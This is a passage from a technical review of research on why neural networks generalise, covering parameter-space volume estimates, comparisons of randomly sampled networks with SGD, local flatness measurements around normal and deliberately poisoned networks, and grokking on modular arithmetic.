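The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the volume of all parameter settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If every weight is either +1 or −1, this is the number of such settings. Even a tiny network has too many possible settings to try them all. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that a single unit with 100 binary weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which would take more than 10¹³ years to try at one per nanosecond.

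Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*, developed their method for models of magnets. For a network with binary weights, it works like this:

1. Start from random weights and set the estimate of g(A, Q) to 1 for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Keep the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise, undo it.
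4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to the number of visits to that combination.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every combination has at least 80% of the average number of visits. Then reset the visit counts, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose there are only two combinations, and one has 1,000 times the volume of the other. At first, the walk visits the larger one nearly all the time, and each visit multiplies its estimate by e. Once it has seven more visits than the smaller one, its estimate is e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as high. Random flips still lead into the larger combination 1,000 times as often as out of it, but the walk now accepts only about one in 1,100 of the moves into it. The two combinations therefore get about equal numbers of visits from then on. Smaller values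 of f bring the estimated ratio closer to 1,000.

This lets the walk reach networks that random guessing would never find, since random labels would match 300 images in ten classes with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. The walk reaches them in small steps because it keeps moving away from accuracies it has already visited often. It also uses the test labels, which would be cheating in ordinary training but is harmless here because the aim is to measure volumes, not to produce a good classifier.

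The method estimates relative volumes, which are enough to test the volume hypothesis. The estimates give the share of settings with perfect training accuracy that fall at each level of test accuracy. Wang and Landau checked the method on a grid of 1,024 magnetic spins, for which the exact counts are known, and their estimates of log g were off by 0.035% on average. Computing exact counts is infeasible for the neural networks in these studies.

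### Typical networks that beat SGD

Ge Zhang tried the method on a small problem in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022). The training set had 20 black and 20 red points, which formed the two arms of a spiral, and the network had to predict a point's colour from its two coordinates. The smallest network had three hidden layers of six units and 116 parameters. Zhang limited every parameter to a fixed range so that the total volume of parameter space was finite.

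He then trained 100 networks for each of eight combinations of network size and training time, using Adam on the full training set. Their average test accuracy was between 71% and 78%. The typical test accuracy at the same training loss, meaning the volume-weighted average over all parameter settings with that loss, was between 83% and 87%. Adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss raised the typical test accuracy at low loss. Explicit regularisation therefore helped even without an optimiser, by changing which settings had low loss.

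Yang and colleagues, a group that includes Ge Zhang, extended this to larger networks and real data. Changing one parameter at a time is slow in a large network, so they used a version of the algorithm that treats the parameters as the positions of atoms and moves them all at once. It uses gradients, but to spread the walk over the different accuracies or losses instead of to minimise the training loss. Their main comparisons, all made at equal training loss, were:

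| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Parameters per example | Typical networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, two colours | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | 3 | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | 9 | Clearly better |
| MNIST, ten digits | 250 | 362 | 1.4 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
| CIFAR-10, deer or frog | 2,500 | 43,604 | 17 | Much better |
| Polymer band gaps | about 449 | 38,501 | 86 | Slightly better or equal |

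The polymer task was to predict an electrical property from a text description of a polymer's structure. Yang and colleagues call this language modelling, but they trained only a small network on the outputs of a fixed language model, so the result provides little evidence about training language models.

SGD still generalised well above chance on the classification tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that good solutions fill so much of the low-loss volume that SGD usually finds one, although its solutions tend to be slightly worse than randomly drawn ones. They suggest that optimisers designed to find typical solutions could do better.

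The advantage of typical networks shrank steadily as the networks got wider. Yang and colleagues used 250 training points from a spiral task with a numerical answer and varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000. They compared typical networks with networks trained with Adam rather than SGD, because SGD did much worse. The advantage had disappeared at width 1,000, where the network had about a million parameters, or 4,000 per training point. They saw the same trend on house prices, MNIST and polymers.

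A shrinking advantage could mean that typical networks get worse with width or that trained networks get better. The evidence on typical networks is mixed. Ge Zhang found that typical solutions on the spiral got worse as networks got wider, while Peleg and Hein found that random solutions stayed about the same and SGD's improved. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the hidden layer's width raised typical accuracy on MNIST by about two points.

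These details come from the 2025 preprint. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in April 2026 as *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. The published abstract makes the same main claims, including the larger advantage in narrow networks, but it no longer mentions networks with up to a million parameters or the conclusion that networks of different sizes need different optimisers. The million-parameter figure could have misled readers, because the advantage had vanished in the network of that size.

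### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues wanted to know why Yang and colleagues' results differed from those of Peleg and Hein, who found that SGD clearly beat guessing on 16 images. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and suggested that random solutions might catch up as the training set grows. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Each training set had equally many images from each of the ten classes.

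Every weight was +1 or −1. The base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. A wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

Covering all possible accuracies would have taken too long, so Pakman and colleagues only considered networks with at most five training errors. They also limited test accuracy to a range of about ten percentage points around the most common value, which they had found in trial runs, so they would have missed any second peak outside it. They split the range among four or six overlapping walks, which occasionally exchanged networks, and then joined the results. The longest case took almost 970 million steps per walk and 645 hours.

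For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous version of each weight for the updates but uses only its sign to make predictions. They combined it with Adam, using either the whole training set or small batches. With the base network, the test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data | Method | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random sampling | 28.5 | 66.6 | 75.0 |
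| MNIST | Full-batch gradient descent | 58.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| MNIST | SGD | 55.9 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random sampling | 31.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full-batch gradient descent | 58.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SGD | 56.3 | 69.4 | 75.7 |

The figures for random sampling are the test accuracies at which the volume of networks that fit the training data perfectly is largest. The volume falls so steeply on both sides of this peak that a network chosen at random from those that fit would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The peak became sharper as the training set grew.

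Full-batch gradient descent and SGD both beat random sampling in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training set size, and gradient descent beat SGD in 16 of them. Peleg and Hein's experiments had left open whether the advantage over random sampling requires batch noise. In these networks, at least, it doesn't.

The calculation used for Peleg and Hein's 16-image training sets also shows how rare the networks found by gradient descent are. A network with 88.5% accuracy is (0.885/0.75)⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely to fit 600 images as one with 75% accuracy. Since the 75% networks still make up most of the volume that fits the images, they must have been more than about 10⁴³ times as common before the training data ruled any networks out. But the base network has about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible settings, so there could still be an enormous number of 88.5% networks for gradient descent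 to find.

### Is the advantage of gradient descent really shrinking?

As the number of images rose from 30 to 300, the gap in test accuracy between training and random sampling shrank for every network on both datasets. From 300 to 600 images, the gap for gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST but shrank in the other five cases. The gap for SGD grew in three of six cases, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. All these increases are small compared with the reported uncertainties, so they may be due to chance. Pakman and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that the advantage diminishes, but the paper's wording, that it "generally diminishes", is more accurate.

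The gap in percentage points is also a generous measure. If two methods both approach 100% accuracy, the gap between them has to shrink eventually, even if one always makes twice as many mistakes. The ratio of their error rates avoids this problem:

| Data | Network | Gap in points with 30, 300 and 600 images | Error of sampling divided by error of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 |
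| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.9 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.7, 1.6, 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random sampling catches up with gradient descent by either measure. On MNIST, its error rate falls more slowly than gradient descent's, so it falls further behind by this measure. The result also depends on the training method. For the base network on MNIST, the ratio is 1.6 with gradient descent and 1.4 with SGD.

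Random sampling, which uses no optimiser, can also be compared with gradient descent by how much each improves on the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. With the base network and 30 MNIST images, sampling beats guessing by 18.5 points and gradient descent beats it by 48.7, so sampling achieves 38% of gradient descent's improvement. With 600 images, it achieves 83%. This supports Pakman and colleagues' view that the architecture accounts for more of the generalisation as data increase. Fan and colleagues similarly found that more training data make generalising minima relatively larger.

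But random sampling uses the data much less efficiently. In all six cases, it was less accurate with 600 images than gradient descent was with 300.

### Data size or spare parameters?

Even if the gap does shrink with more data, that doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues got the opposite result to Pakman and colleagues, because both used similar numbers of training images. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST test, with 250 images, typical networks beat SGD by 8 points. In Pakman and colleagues' test, with 300, the base network did 11.7 points worse under random sampling than under SGD.

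Typical networks scored 76% in Yang and colleagues' study and 67% in Pakman and colleagues' study, while networks trained with SGD scored 68% and 78% respectively. Yang and colleagues' tiny network was therefore harder to train well, and its typical solutions were better.

The spiral results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues used only 40 training points, slightly more than Peleg and Hein's 32 images, and typical networks still did much better than SGD. This comparison is weaker than the one on MNIST, because 40 points in two dimensions may give a network more information than 32 images do.

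The degree of overparameterisation could explain the difference instead. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 1.4 parameters per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' networks had between about 127 and 5,100. With so few parameters per image, a network may have few solutions that fit the training images but fail on other images, and SGD may also have trouble finding the best solutions. Adding data to a fixed network reduces the number of parameters per image, so this explanation also predicts that the gap shrinks, as Pakman and colleagues found. Varying the amount of data alone therefore can't separate the two explanations in their experiment.

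Yang and colleagues' width experiment is the best evidence for this alternative, because they kept the data fixed and the advantage of typical networks disappeared as they added parameters. Peleg and Hein's results on width are also consistent with it.

Pakman and colleagues' own results are less clear. Going from the base network to the wider one doubles the number of parameters per image. For all three training set sizes, the gap between gradient descent and sampling then grew on Fashion-MNIST but shrank on MNIST. The base network with 300 images and the wider network with 600 both have about 253 parameters per image. The gap was smaller with 600 images, at 11.9 points instead of 16.6 on MNIST and 11.5 instead of 14.4 on Fashion-MNIST. But the error ratios were almost identical, at 2.0 and 2.1 on MNIST and 1.6 both times on Fashion-MNIST. Two pairs of results are too few to settle the matter,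 especially when the gap and the ratio give different answers.

Overparameterisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues' typical networks were still about as good as trained ones with 4,000 parameters per training point, while Pakman and colleagues' were much worse than trained ones with only 127 parameters per point.

### Two other differences between the studies

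Yang and colleagues also defined a good fit more strictly, comparing networks at the same low training loss and limiting the size of the weights. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, accepted any network that classified every training image correctly, even by a tiny margin. Yang and colleagues found that typical test accuracy on MNIST kept rising until the training loss fell to about 0.018, which with the usual classification loss corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label.

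The earlier training example at (1, 2), labelled +1, shows why this matters for a linear classifier. If a random weight vector only has to classify the example correctly, it can point up to 90 degrees away from (1, 2). If the vector can be at most 2 units long and the loss must be below 0.018, it has to point within about 26 degrees. Requiring a low loss with weights of limited size therefore selects large margins, which gradient descent also tends to find. Typical networks in Yang and colleagues' sense might therefore generalise better than those that merely make no training errors.

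The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because one study compares SGD with a random network that has the same low loss, and the other compares it with a random network that makes no mistakes. The volume hypothesis, as Pakman and colleagues define it, concerns the second comparison.

Random sampling may also be at a disadvantage when weights are binary. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, analysed a simple model with binary weights, using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. They found that most exact solutions are isolated, with no others nearby, and generalise poorly even when the model has far more weights than examples. Much rarer solutions lie in dense clusters and generalise well.

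They confirmed this in simulations with 20 weights per training example. Simulated annealing, a slow random search that samples typical solutions, generalised much worse than three efficient algorithms, including a version of SGD for binary weights. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) describes a rigorous proof that typical solutions are isolated in a related model. If the same is true of Pakman and colleagues' networks, part of the gap they measured comes from the binary weights. A random walk could also miss many isolated solutions, which would make their estimate of typical accuracy too high.

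Binary weights can't explain Peleg and Hein's results, though, because their networks had continuous weights and SGD still beat guessing by a wide margin.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the effect of data size from that of overparameterisation, researchers would need to vary the number of training images and the number of parameters independently. They could train convolutional networks from one family, with continuous weights and from a few hundred to about 76,000 parameters, on 30, 250 and 600 MNIST images wherever the network is large enough to fit them. For each combination, they would compare the typical test accuracy of networks that fit the training images perfectly with that of networks trained with carefully tuned gradient descent.

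If the gap depends on data size, small and large networks should show similar gaps on the same 250 images, and the gap should shrink with more images even if the number of parameters grows in proportion. If it depends on overparameterisation, typical solutions should match or beat gradient descent in the small network but not in the large one, and the gap should stay about the same when images and parameters increase together. Reporting error ratios as well as gaps would be important, since the two measures already disagree on MNIST.

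Researchers could then repeat a few of the combinations with binary weights, and with a low training loss required instead of zero errors. If typical networks generalised as well as those found by gradient descent only under the low-loss requirement, the disagreement would be mostly about what counts as fitting the data. The larger networks would take a long time to study, given that some of Pakman and colleagues' estimates took weeks, but researchers could start with a 362-parameter network trained on 250 images, which would take much less. Yang and colleagues have already estimated its volumes at each training loss, so researchers would mainly need to add an estimate for all the networks that make no training errors.

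## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Estimating the total volume of all solutions can take weeks even for a small network. Measuring the region around one trained network takes much less computation, because it only requires shifting the network's weights in random directions and measuring the loss. Huang and colleagues used such measurements to explain why SGD avoids the overfitted minima close to its path.

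Huang and colleagues first tested how much the choice of optimiser matters by training VGG13, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't follow the gradient. All 13 generalised far better than the linear model that had scored 49%. They concluded that good generalisation comes largely from the shape of the loss, not from the optimiser alone. But all 13 methods improve a network step by step, so they could share the bias that gave SGD its advantage over guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

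### Networks trained to fail

To make a poisoned network, Huang and colleagues minimise

(1 − β) × mean of −log p over the training set + β × mean of −log(1 − p) over the poison set,

where p is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct label. The poison set contains extra examples from the same source as the training data. The second term is close to zero only if the network gives almost no probability to the correct labels of these examples. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each batch, and varying it produces networks with different test accuracies.

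One of their tasks was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers with 531,000 extra images that they could use as poison. They trained a normal and a poisoned ResNet-18 with the same settings and initialisation. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%.

To measure the region around a network with n parameters, they moved in a random direction until the training loss reached 0.1 and recorded the distance r. The volume is

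V = ωₙ × average of rⁿ over all directions,

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two parameters, this is π times the average of r², which for a circle is the usual formula for its area. Huang and colleagues estimated the average from 3,000 random directions.

On SVHN, the regions around good minima were at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large as those around bad ones. In a network the size of the researchers' CIFAR-10 ResNet, a radius 9% larger in every direction would be enough to produce this ratio.

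Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin, the distance between the training examples and the network's class boundaries. On a two-class spiral task, the poisoned network left many training points in small regions surrounded by the other class. Slight changes to the weights moved the boundaries past these points, so the loss rose quickly.

This explanation predicts that networks will fail when the correct boundary has to pass close to the data. Huang and colleagues tested it with rings of red and blue points that a circle could separate. SGD found the circle when the gap between the rings was wide, but when they narrowed the gap, it found a boundary that picked out some of the red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones.

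Sharp solutions can also generalise perfectly. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that tighter boundaries between two classes could make a solution sharper even when it made no mistakes on new data. A small region may therefore just mean that the task requires fine distinctions.

### Why the estimates are far too small

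Averaging rⁿ works well for a ball but badly for a long, thin region. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along 500 axes and 10 units along the other 500. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the region's edge, so r is nearly always close to 1.407. Raising this to the 1,000th power gives an estimate of only about 10¹⁴⁸ times the ball's volume.

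Averaging over all possible directions still gives the correct volume, but almost all of that average comes from directions so close to the long axes that random sampling would never find one in practice. Even the best of 3,000 random directions would typically give an estimate more than 300 orders of magnitude too small. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimates are usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

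However, large overestimates are practically impossible, because the probability that an average of positive numbers exceeds its expected value by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ. The larger of two estimates of the same volume is therefore almost certainly more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the method by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get a vector v, measure r along v, and average rⁿ/|v|ⁿ. In the ellipsoid example, a suitable P stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor, so every direction gives the exact answer, 10⁵⁰⁰.

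For large networks, they estimate which directions are flat from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each parameter. On a network with 4,810 parameters, they could also use the full matrix of second derivatives, which should contain more information, but the resulting estimates were hardly better than those from random directions. They don't know why, or how close even their best estimates are to the true volumes.

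### Measuring under the prior

Scherlis and Belrose also changed the quantity they measure. Along each direction from the network, they add up the prior probability of the points within the region, which keeps the result finite. A network can then have a small local volume either because the region around it is small or because its weights are so large that they are unlikely under the prior.

The region here is defined by the network's predictions instead of its loss. A point belongs to the region if its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained network, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ, is below 0.01. With two classes, changing a prediction from 50% to 57% gives a divergence of about this size. Regions defined this way are more compact and easier to measure than regions defined by loss. But they leave out networks that fit the training data equally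 well and make different predictions elsewhere, so their volume isn't the volume of the whole low-loss region.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated that a random draw would land in this region with probability

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude per parameter, which looks too much. Rounding every weight to about seven significant digits would hardly change a model's predictions, and for a weight of ordinary size this costs only seven or eight orders of magnitude. Either the estimate is still much too small, or training moved many weights well outside the range that the prior favours.

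They then compared a normal and a poisoned ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the improved sampling. Its volume was also smaller when they measured it on the clean training images, on which the two networks behave alike. However, without the improved sampling, a single direction drawn by chance dominated the estimate for the normal network, so such comparisons can be fragile.

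For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on validation and poison images diverged widely. Scherlis and Belrose explain that local volume shrinks as a network learns, and that poisoning slowed learning at first. A larger volume is therefore a sign of better generalisation only when the networks being compared fit the training data about equally well.

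Later tests of the method were discouraging. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, measured randomly initialised networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales, using 100 random starts for each combination. Deeper networks and larger weights should produce more complex functions and so smaller volumes, but the group did not find this pattern. Local volume also did not predict how well different networks learned a simple arithmetic task. After getting more negative results when trying to detect misaligned models and unusual inputs, EleutherAI had no plans to continue this research.

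### SGD does not sample a region evenly

Even exact volumes would predict where SGD ends only if its chance of reaching a solution were proportional to that solution's volume. Scherlis and Belrose show that this isn't the case within a single low-loss region.

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and the starting points are spread equally in both. Points drawn at random from the region below some low loss would spread twice as widely in the flatter direction. Gradient descent with tiny steps instead multiplies the spread by e⁻ᵗ in the flatter direction and e⁻⁴ᵗ in the steeper one, where t is the training time. By t = 2, the spread is about 400 times as wide in the flatter direction as in the steeper one.

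Noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually correct this, but batch noise tends to be stronger in steeper directions. If its variance is proportional to the curvature, the two spreads end up equal, whereas fair sampling would give a ratio of 2.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose that SGD is fair only between regions, meaning that its chance of ending in a region is proportional to that region's volume under the prior. Their measurements don't test this, because they show how large some regions are but not how often training reaches them. To test it, they suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would measure the basins of attraction that Wu and colleagues wrote about, and comparing their volumes with those of the low-loss regions would show directly how far volume determines the outcome.

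### More correct data also gives smaller regions

A poisoned network has to fit the poison examples as well as the training data, and fitting more examples might by itself make its region smaller. To check this, Fan and colleagues also trained networks on extra examples with correct labels. They measured all the regions on the small dataset that the networks shared. They counted points with a loss below 0.1 along 500 random directions, scaling each direction to the size of the network's weights to limit the effect of rescaling the layers.

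Poisoned networks again had smaller regions, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well as on the spiral. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training set was enough to make the regions visibly smaller, except in some CIFAR-10 runs.

But more correct data also made the regions smaller. An MLP trained on 60 MNIST images scored 67.5% on test images, and one trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the second network had the smaller region when measured by the loss on those images, so the flatter solution generalised much worse. Comparing the longest, average or shortest distances gave the same result, as did using other loss thresholds.

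The margin may explain this. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the true boundary between two classes is at 0, and the only training examples are at −0.2 and 1. A network with the largest possible margin has its boundary at 0.4, which is 0.6 from each example, but it misclassifies every input between 0 and 0.4. A network trained on thousands of examples has its boundary at 0 and classifies every input correctly, but its margin on the original two examples is only 0.2.

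These results support the claim that gradient descent favours large regions, since training on 60 images never led to the much better solution with the smaller region. They also show that this preference, which helps SGD avoid poisoned solutions, can limit generalisation by keeping SGD away from excellent solutions that fit the data.

Wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions more than the same number of correct ones did. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that most small regions belong to poor solutions and only a few to very good ones. This is plausible and would explain why searching for sharp solutions is a bad strategy, but they measured the regions' sizes and didn't count them.

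### How the regions shrink with data

On MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, when loss was measured on a given set of training data, the network trained on that set had a larger low-loss region around it than networks trained on more data. Adding data changes which region is largest. As new images are added, a network trained on 60 images soon exceeds the loss threshold, so its region vanishes, while the region around a network trained on more data remains.

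The region around the solution that training finds also gets smaller as the dataset grows. Over three orders of magnitude in dataset size D, Fan and colleagues found a power law for the largest distance they measured,

r_max ∝ D^α.

For the MNIST network, α was about −0.18, so 1,000 times as many images reduced the distance by a factor of about 3.6. With the network's 235,146 parameters, this reduces the estimated volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The results for different tasks and training methods were:

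| Network and data | α | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data (%) | Test accuracy with all the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | −0.18 | 67.5 | 97.7 |
| MLP, MNIST, trained with SGD | −0.14 | 68.1 | 97.9 |
| MLP, MNIST, trained with SAM | −0.15 | 67.8 | 97.8 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | 70.5 | 99.1 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 19.7 | 52.8 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 23.0 | 75.5 |
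| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | −0.37 | 63.9 | 88.2 |

The other networks used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. On the same images, the methods that generalised better had regions that shrank more slowly. Fan and colleagues suggest that, with these methods, the loss on a small dataset already resembles the loss on unlimited data, so adding examples changes it less. But the exponent depends heavily on how one measures it. For the MNIST network, lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.26, and leaving out the scaling of directions changed it to −0.09.

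Regions can occasionally grow with more data. When Fan and colleagues trained a network on images with very uneven numbers per class, its region was smaller on a balanced subset than on the full training set.

The spiral was a more important exception. With enough training points, the region around the solution that training found was no longer larger than the regions around solutions from bigger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that such small regions may be numerous enough to make up for their size. But the differences in volume were no larger than the variation between random seeds, and the choice of loss threshold could change which region looked larger. Without a count of the regions, their explanation is only a guess, and it could reconcile the volume hypothesis with almost any measurement of a single region.

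### Flatter networks on the same data

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat solutions, gave larger regions and modestly better test accuracy than AdamW on the same data. The improvement was largest on the spiral with few training points. Smaller batches also gave larger regions and better accuracy on MNIST, as Keskar and colleagues had found. Flatter solutions can generalise better when the data are fixed, even though training on more data gives solutions that generalise better but are sharper. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relationship between flatness and generalisation was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

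SGD's regions were generally smaller than AdamW's, although SGD generalised slightly better. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam may generalise worse because they give up some of the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. If so, AdamW should have found the smaller regions. The result is only weak evidence against their suggestion, because the accuracies differed by just 0.2 percentage points.

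### Many small regions can outweigh a large one

A similarly large number of bad regions could offset the ratio of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ between the volumes of one good and one bad region on SVHN. Each image has nine possible wrong labels, so there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to mislabel 10,500 of them. If each way had its own region as large as those around the poisoned networks, their total volume could match that of one good region at the smallest ratio that Huang and colleagues reported. Good solutions may also have many separate regions, and nobody has counted either kind.

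The measured regions also aren't a random sample, because each surrounds a network that an optimiser found. If optimisers favour large regions, the typical good or bad region could be much smaller than those measured.

The isolated solutions that Baldassi and colleagues found in models with binary weights are an extreme case of small regions. One such model, the binary perceptron, is a single unit with n weights, each +1 or −1, that has to fit αn random constraints, which stand in for training examples. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that for every α above zero at which solutions exist, almost all solutions are isolated when n is large. Getting from one of them to any other solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the weights.

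The reason is that roughly √n of the constraints are so close to failing that flipping one weight can break them. With 10,000 weights, that is around 100 constraints. If each had an even chance of still holding after the flip, the probability that all of them held would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Efficient algorithms nevertheless find solutions when α is small. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that one such algorithm finds them in a rare connected cluster that stretches across almost the whole space. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved that algorithms which set the weights one at a time and never change them almost never reach an isolated solution. When only a few weights are left to set, any two solutions still available differ only in those weights, so neither is isolated. The algorithm could therefore reach an isolated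 solution only by picking the one correct setting of the remaining weights.

A successful algorithm can therefore end in an enormous cluster that contains almost none of the solutions, so the size of the region an algorithm finds can be a very poor guide to where most solutions are. The results don't show which solutions generalise, because SGD works differently from these algorithms and the constraints in this model are random.

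Adding up all the regions that compute the same function avoids part of this problem. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that flatness correlated with generalisation only in some experiments, while the prior probability of the whole function was a much more robust predictor. But the probability of a single function doesn't give the total volume of good or bad functions, because there can be vastly more bad functions than good ones. Comparing those totals requires estimates like those of Pakman and colleagues.

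## Modular arithmetic, where generalisation comes long after memorisation

A network trained on modular arithmetic can overfit first and then, much later in the same run, find a solution that generalises. Researchers can therefore study what causes the change while the training data stay the same.

Addition modulo 97 means adding two numbers between 0 and 96 and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The 9,409 possible sums form a table with 97 rows and 97 columns. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, without any indication that 61 comes after 60, so at first its accuracy is about 1%, the same as random guessing.

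### A million steps to fill in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97, or about 4,700 examples. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

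The delay is longer when the network trains on less data. Another of their tables contained the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. The network always fitted its training entries within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. But when it trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, reaching 99% takes five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise almost together.

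The network did not generalise on every table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training entries but failed to generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also compared regularisers on the table of rearrangements, again with 100,000 steps. Weight decay worked best by far, cutting the data needed to less than half of what most alternatives required. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, so the benefit of weight decay comes only partly from a preference for small weights. Noise from random batches helped too, as did noise added to the weights or the updates. When trained on a large enough share of the table, however, the network generalised to some extent even with full batches and no weight decay or added noise.

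The famous division run had no weight decay either. Power and colleagues left it out, and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to two mechanisms that a network can use to fit its training entries. One memorises the entries and the other computes the rule. Both can develop in the same network, which adds their outputs together.

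The network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. Once the correct answer scores highest on every training example, widening its lead can still lower the loss, but a wider lead requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore favours the mechanism that produces the wider lead for a given weight norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one. They propose that the network memorises first because memorising is quicker to learn. As the rule develops more slowly, the network can lower its total loss by shifting weight norm from memorisation to the rule.

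They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent learned how strongly to use each. Test performance improved after a delay only when the first table was both more efficient and slower to learn.

Which mechanism is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising network has to store something for every example, while the rule stays the same however many examples there are. Suppose that, to give the correct answer a certain lead over the others, memorising takes a squared weight norm of 0.5 per example and the rule takes 700 in total. Memorising then needs a smaller norm than the rule below 1,400 examples and a larger one above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

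Their measurements on addition modulo 113 fit this account. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rule needed the same norm at every training set size, although the norm varied considerably between random seeds.

### Reversing the process with less data

If the account is right, a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising when most of its training data are removed. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table and then continued training them on only part of it. When the remaining part was small enough, accuracy on the removed entries fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking.

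The change was abrupt and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory predicts this, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which mechanism needs the smaller norm. This is a strong test, since the networks started from a solution that already fitted all the remaining examples and generalised perfectly. It also shows that explicit regularisation can destroy good generalisation when there is too little data.

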